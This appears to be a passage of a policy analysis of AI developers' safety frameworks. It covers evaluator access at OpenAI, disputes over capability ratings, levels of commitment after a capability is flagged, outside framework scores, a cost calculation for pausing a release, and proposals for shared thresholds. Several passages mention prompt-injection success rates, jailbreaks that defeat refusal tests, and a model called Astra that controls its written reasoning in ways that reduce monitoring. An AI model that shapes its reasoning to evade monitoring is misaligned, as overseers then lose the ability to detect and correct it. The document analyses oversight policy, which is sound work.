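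Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work with OpenAI, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of their agreement. A statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives other terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

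OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. In September, it published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before a report came out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but is harder to justify for a disputed capability rating, which the public may need to know about before the model's release.

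Critics argue that OpenAI's new AI safety program falls short of Sam Altman's September promise that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the pre-approved list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

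*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) also argues against relying too heavily on private access, however deep. Cotra thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young for audits in the usual sense, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk, and wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards together. This argument is strong for judgments such as how much AI speeds up research, where experts read the same data differently. It is much weaker for working exploits or instructions for making pathogens, because publishing those would do harm.

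### Disputes over classifications

So far, public challenges to developers' classifications appear to have come from watchdogs and evaluators, and no regulator is publicly known to have contested one. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group said the company had not put in place the misalignment protections its own framework required.

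OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said those protections were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, which its tests had not shown. On that reading, OpenAI's judgment about long-range autonomy, a Research Category, decided whether a requirement for cybersecurity, a Tracked Category, applied. Research Categories have no thresholds, so outsiders have no fixed test for challenging that judgment, even though it can have legal consequences.

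METR had access to internal evidence when it challenged Anthropic. After criticizing the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, METR published an updated review alongside the original. The updated review anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

The dispute over Anthropic's August report was about whether the company's July models had already crossed its threshold for automated research. METR published its view on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report and four days before Anthropic published the system card for its next model. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information but did not suppress the disagreement, and it had no duty to reclassify the July models in response.

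## Whether a flag without a required response is adequate

A flag is a developer's written statement that a capability may contribute to severe harm. Many flags don't require anyone to act, and neither did METR's challenge to Anthropic. Whether a flag is enough depends on what the developer has promised to do after raising it.

### Five levels of commitment

Developers' promises fall into five levels, according to how much the developer owes once it has raised a flag.

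| Level | What the developer owes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name only | Nothing further | Anthropic names robotics and energy as fields where rapid automated research could be dangerous, but does not currently test for it |
| 2. Duty to research | Study of the danger and better tests | OpenAI's general commitments for Research Categories |
| 3. Default hold | A stop until it has made a decision | OpenAI's halt on developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards |
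| 4. Conditional safeguards | Adequate protection once a model meets a stated condition | OpenAI's rule that safeguards for a High model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release |
| 5. Specified safeguards with a test | Protection that passes a test the developer set in advance | xAI's rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests |

Some entries in OpenAI's list of potential responses for Research Categories would be at level 4 if the company dropped the word "potential". Anthropic's former investigation list was at level 2. Google's requirement for a safety case at its Critical levels is at level 4, and so is Microsoft's promise to pause if it cannot sufficiently reduce any risk.

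OpenAI comes closest to level 5 in its security rules. For a High model, it requires specific practices, such as multi-factor authentication and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that outsiders cannot judge a company's security from principles like these, and favors statements that, for example, competent testers tried a particular attack and failed. OpenAI's staff must also set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard against misuse. If the company published those thresholds before it had a model to release, they would amount to a level 5 rule.

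A higher level makes a promise easier to check, but not necessarily more protective. xAI's honesty test is at level 5, yet a model can pass it while lying almost half the time. A level 3 hold could prevent much more harm if the company took it seriously.

A developer probably cannot promise more than Level 3 for an unfamiliar capability, because it cannot name the right safeguard for a danger it does not understand. But OpenAI's halt applies only to models rated Critical in one of its three Tracked Categories, and neither Anthropic nor Google promises to hold back a model while studying a capability outside its list.

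### Reasons to leave the response open

A company that writes its response too early may choose the wrong one. In 2023, OpenAI planned to check its safeguards by repeating its dangerous-capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. In April 2025, it called this approach "flawed" and dropped it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a safeguarded model usually refuses when a tester simply asks, so it gets a reassuring score even though a user with a jailbreak could still obtain the answer. If OpenAI had been unable to change that rule, it could have kept approving weak safeguards.

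However, OpenAI changed the rule sixteen months after publishing it. A published rule also gives critics something specific to correct. The risk of choosing badly is a good argument against a level 5 promise for a poorly understood capability, but a weak one against a default hold, which does not commit the developer to any particular safeguard.

Developers also lack reliable ways to measure either dangers or protections. In its September post on safety cases, OpenAI wrote that the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) reports that attackers who get ten attempts succeed about half the time with prompt injection, which uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards. It adds that companies build and release models so quickly that researchers struggle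 to test safeguards under realistic conditions. A developer might therefore be unable to show that it had provided a promised level of protection against a new ability.

Yet developers have already acted on uncertain measurements. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. All three had listed biological weapons in their frameworks. If a result were equally ambiguous for an unlisted capability, the company would have to decide from scratch whether to do anything.

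Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They argue that because dangerous capabilities may arrive unexpectedly, companies should specify their mitigations in advance and leave a safety margin. The disagreement is partly about how much developers can usefully prepare before anyone understands the danger. Developers can set up strong security and access limits early, but they can't build filters for a particular kind of request until they know which requests are dangerous.

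A third reason for flexibility is that the same ability may help defenders. A model that finds security flaws can help software companies repair them, and a hold would keep those companies from using it. But this benefit depends on who gets access first. OpenAI's program for approved security workers let some defenders benefit from Astra while the company restricted everyone else's access. This argument therefore supports limited access more than it supports having no planned response.

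### What can go wrong without a required response

If a framework doesn't commit a developer to a response, nobody can show that the developer broke a commitment by not responding. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. Companies also tend to promise to develop mitigations later. Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks, as California law does, doesn't oblige them to do anything the frameworks leave out. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

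When a framework doesn't require a response to a flagged capability, public criticism and pressure from staff can still influence the company. But doing nothing might not violate the framework, so an employee who reports the inaction has a weaker case.

A company that leaves its response open may also have to choose one just before a planned release, when delay is most expensive. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* alleges that OpenAI has rushed tests to avoid postponing a launch. The commentary suggests that a company unwilling to delay should leave a safety buffer so that it can act before a model reaches the threshold.

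OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is evidence that leaders can resist this pressure. But cybersecurity already had a Critical threshold and an incomplete rule on halting development, so the pause is weaker evidence of what a company would do about a capability with no threshold.

A separate problem is that OpenAI sets no deadline. It promises to review each Research Category "periodically", without saying how often. It listed all five in April 2025, when it said that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks without safeguards. By early December 2026, almost twenty months later, it had released three models that it rated Critical in cybersecurity, but none of the five Research Categories appears to have become a Tracked Category.

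Some of the research may need that long. OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, for instance, and a deadline would not change that. But a deadline can require the company to decide how to treat its models while the scientific question stays open.

### How outside reviewers scored the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion and gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score.

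Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and the Canadian company Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by adopting the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
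| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is more informative than the low median because it reflects practices that competitors have already promised to follow. A developer would find these harder to dismiss than the standards of nuclear power, which it could reasonably say no AI developer can yet meet. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries without waiting for better AI research.

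Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring involved subjective judgment. One of them, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier work that supplied the scoring criteria. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks, so the individual scores are partly out of date.

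The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert opinion instead of detailed scoring. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they chose. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

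For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. No other company scored above a D. The institute concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. It urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic to restore its earlier commitments to pause.

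The two reviews rank Anthropic first and agree on many weaknesses, but they are not fully independent. The institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have almost the same names as SaferAI's four areas, so the same features would tend to score well in both.

A third review, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), examines what the framework requires OpenAI's leaders to do. It uses a method from the study of affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for its users. In its terms, a low fence "requests" that people keep off the grass, while a high wall "demands" it. Coggins and colleagues judged whether each feature of version 2 of the framework allows, encourages, requests, demands, discourages or refuses an action, and for whom.

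They reached three main findings:

- The framework requests tests for only a small minority of AI risks and demands none. They compared it with a list of 24 risk categories from researchers at MIT and found that it gave low priority to testing in 21.
- It encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" capability for severe harm, because OpenAI removed that level and attached no safeguards to it.
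- It allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, since leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations or act without them.

The third finding is the most convincing. It also points to a weakness that the five levels don't capture, because a chief executive who can accept any remaining risk can override a level 5 rule as easily as a level 2 one. The board can reverse the decision but isn't required to.

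The other findings are weaker. Many of the 24 categories, such as toxic content and unequal performance across groups, have little to do with sudden catastrophe, and OpenAI handles some of them under other policies. Removing the medium level may have encouraged releases, but OpenAI defines High as the point where a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm, so some level below it has to be acceptable. Coggins and colleagues also stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard hardly any voluntary policy could require anything.

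They did not systematically study how the framework interacts with regulation, which has since made some of OpenAI's published promises enforceable. All three reviews predate the August pause, and none tests whether companies with higher-scoring frameworks behave more safely.

### What a hold is worth

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what a developer would need to know before deciding whether to hold back a model.

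Suppose a developer has flagged a capability in a finished model. The developer estimates a 5 percent chance that releasing the model now would add $2 billion a week to the world's expected losses, for example through a 1 percent chance each week of a $200 billion disaster. Holding the model back would cost $60 million a week in lost revenue and delayed benefits.

Holding the model back would avoid an expected loss of $100 million a week (a 5 percent chance of losing $2 billion). That is more than the $60 million the hold would cost, so the developer should hold the model back. If the chance were 2 percent, the avoided loss would be only $40 million, and the developer should release the model. The break-even chance is 3 percent ($60 million divided by $2 billion).

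The statement that a capability "could contribute to severe harm" is true whether the risk is 2 percent or 5 percent, so a flag alone is consistent with either answer. OpenAI's staff must assess the remaining risk when they write a Safeguards Report, but a capability that is only in a Research Category does not by itself trigger that report, so it is possible that nobody will ever make the estimate needed to choose between the two answers.

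Other assumptions can move the break-even point a long way.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 3% |
| Competitors release similar models, so the hold prevents only half the loss | 6% |
| The developer counts only the tenth of the loss that it would bear itself | 30% |
| A one-week hold settles whether the danger is real, and would otherwise prevent ten weeks of loss | 0.3% |
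| The same, but settling the question takes four weeks | 1.2% |

The second row supports developers who argue that pausing alone achieves little, because at 5 percent the hold would no longer be worthwhile. The third row shows why it is dangerous to let the company decide in private. Most of the loss would fall on other people, while waiting would mostly hurt the company, so a company considering only its own interests would release the model far too readily.

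The last two rows favor a short hold to gather information. The developer accepts a few weeks of delay and, if the danger is real, avoids a much longer period of loss. The table leaves out the loss from any further delay after the developer confirms the danger, but including it would change these two figures only slightly. The four-week case is fairly realistic, since OpenAI took almost four weeks to confirm that Astra was Critical. But a hold is this beneficial only if the developer has a test that can show whether the danger is real, because otherwise the delay is open-ended.

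A range of probabilities may be enough to make the decision, even if nobody can put a sensible single figure on an unprecedented capability. In the basic example, the decision is clear if every plausible estimate is below 1 percent, or if every one is above 10 percent. If the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the developer has a good reason to hold the model briefly and find out more.

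### How the EU handles drug-safety signals

Medicines regulators also have to respond to warnings before they know whether the danger is real. In the European Union, a safety signal is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a new harm, or that a known harm has a new aspect. The evidence must be strong enough to justify checking, but it need not establish that the medicine is the cause.

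Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline on signal management, staff at the agency, a national regulator or the manufacturer first check that the evidence justifies further analysis. A designated assessor then has 30 days to decide whether to confirm the signal. Confirmed signals go to the agency's safety committee, which normally meets every month. The committee decides how urgent each one is and can set a deadline for the manufacturer to supply more data.

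The committee may eventually recommend a new warning, another study, tighter restrictions or only routine monitoring, and the agency publishes the recommendation. If a manufacturer finds a problem that could need urgent action, it must notify the authorities within three working days.

The medicine usually stays on sale during the procedure, so the procedure is closer to a duty to research, with steps, dates and a responsible decision-maker, than to a default hold. The deadlines start even if nobody yet knows the cause of the harm or the right remedy. An AI developer could likewise commit to a procedure without choosing a safeguard too early.

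The comparison has limits. A medicine must pass clinical trials and win approval before it goes on sale, and an independent regulator makes the later decisions, whereas AI developers mostly judge their own models. Harm from a medicine also tends to appear one patient at a time, so regulators have a chance to notice a pattern before very many people are harmed. Catastrophic misuse of AI might not be preceded by smaller cases, which is a reason to be stricter with AI during the investigation.

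AI developers would also need shorter deadlines. A 30-day deadline counted from 6 August, when OpenAI first concluded that Astra might be Critical, would have fallen on 5 September, two days after the release. A rule for AI should therefore require a decision by a fixed date or before the next release or large training run, whichever comes first.

### Designs between a bare flag and a full rule

Like this kind of procedure, a framework could require a named owner, a decision date, interim limits and a public reason for inaction, while leaving the choice of final safeguard open.

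A named owner is a person who has to follow up on the flag. Stelling and colleagues gave developers a median score of zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. An owner matters most for capabilities that cut across subjects, which separate teams for biology and cybersecurity might each leave to the other. But an owner without authority or a deadline may achieve little, particularly if the chief executive can overrule them.

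A decision date stops a flag from staying open indefinitely, but a developer with weak evidence may decide on that date that no response is necessary. The framework can reduce this risk by stating what happens if the evidence is still unclear. For example, it could keep the interim limits in place and allow one extension if the developer gives reasons for it.

Developers can set interim limits before they fully understand a capability. OpenAI's framework already lists many suitable measures as examples of safeguards for High models, including restricting a model's internet access and credentials, limiting how often people can use it, checking users' identities and releasing it to wider groups in stages. None of these requires knowing exactly what the model might do. They would slow down legitimate users, and access limits give little protection if the danger comes from the model's use inside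 the company. In that case, the developer could restrict internal use to safety testing.

Requiring a company to explain publicly why it didn't act on a flag is the least burdensome of the four options. OpenAI already promises to acknowledge publicly if it lowers its safeguards because of a competitor's release, but it makes no similar promise when it decides not to respond to a flag. A short explanation could omit dangerous details and still show outsiders what the company had considered. It would also leave a record to compare with events if the capability later caused harm. But a company could satisfy the rule with a vague paragraph, so the framework should at least require the company to estimate the risk and state what evidence would change its decision.

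Astra's greater control over its written reasoning shows what these features would add. OpenAI says it will accept no further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit, but it has not published that limit. With the four features, OpenAI would name the person responsible, set a date for publishing the limit, restrict the model's most sensitive uses until then, and explain any decision that no further action was necessary. It could do this before knowing how the ability arose or how best to counter it.

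Another intermediate design is OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Sam Altman said on 14 September that OpenAI had begun writing safety cases before runs it expects to greatly increase capability (李, in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*). The training run itself triggers this requirement, so it applies even if nobody has flagged anything.

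That helps with unplanned capabilities. However, a safety case addresses the risks its writers have thought of, so it can miss the same abilities that a list of categories leaves out. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", which suggests its present documents are less rigorous. The design would be stronger if developers also had to stop and revise the document whenever a run produced an ability the document didn't cover.

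### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

In the hold calculation, competition doubled the break-even probability, because a hold prevents less harm if other companies release similar models. If all the leading developers followed the same rule, it would remove much of this problem and could also reduce each developer's losses from a hold.

OpenAI argued for such rules in the autumn of 2026. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. The Wallstreetcn article also cites a report by *The Information* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body. Altman argued that the companies should begin without waiting for legislation, though he thought worldwide coordination would need governments.

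On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and said that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each successive capability threshold. The education researcher Stephen Downes dismissed OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a developer that failed the check would have to stop, but the strength of the limits would depend on the process for changing them.

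The proposal would place a default hold at each threshold. Unlike OpenAI's existing halt rule, the hold would not depend on a list of dangerous subjects. If a model reached a threshold through general ability alone, the developer would have to stop and show that its safeguards were adequate, even if nobody had flagged a particular skill. This would fill much of the gap at level 3.

It requires a way to measure general ability across companies. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores as a first step, although this lets competitors see where the company stands.

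Perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing power because it also reflects improvements in how efficiently developers use that power. But Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the score covers only pre-training, and that companies are hard to compare because the score varies with the test data and with how a developer divides text into tokens.

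The published scores show how serious the first problem is. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart and its models became far more capable in that time, mostly through post-training and longer reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone could have missed nearly all of that progress. The scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more useful for current models. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the trend may be an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test text.

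Even an accurate score would not identify the danger, because particular abilities often do not follow loss predictably. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Developers could use the score to decide when to look harder, but they would still need broad tests and open-ended searches to find out what had changed. OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity alongside other tests is therefore sensible.

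OpenAI chose monitoring as the subject of the first check. Monitoring is well suited to unplanned capabilities because it can reveal behavior that no test anticipated. The check is also urgent because Astra can control its reasoning.

In its July index, the Future of Life Institute criticized earlier calls for a coordinated pause because they did not define what would trigger it, what would lift it or who would judge. The November proposal offers a possible measure for the trigger but no figure. It also says what the first check would cover, without setting a standard for passing it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that an agreement would be clearer if it named who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. If developers each reviewed their own evidence, they might all stop at the same threshold and then resume under very different standards.
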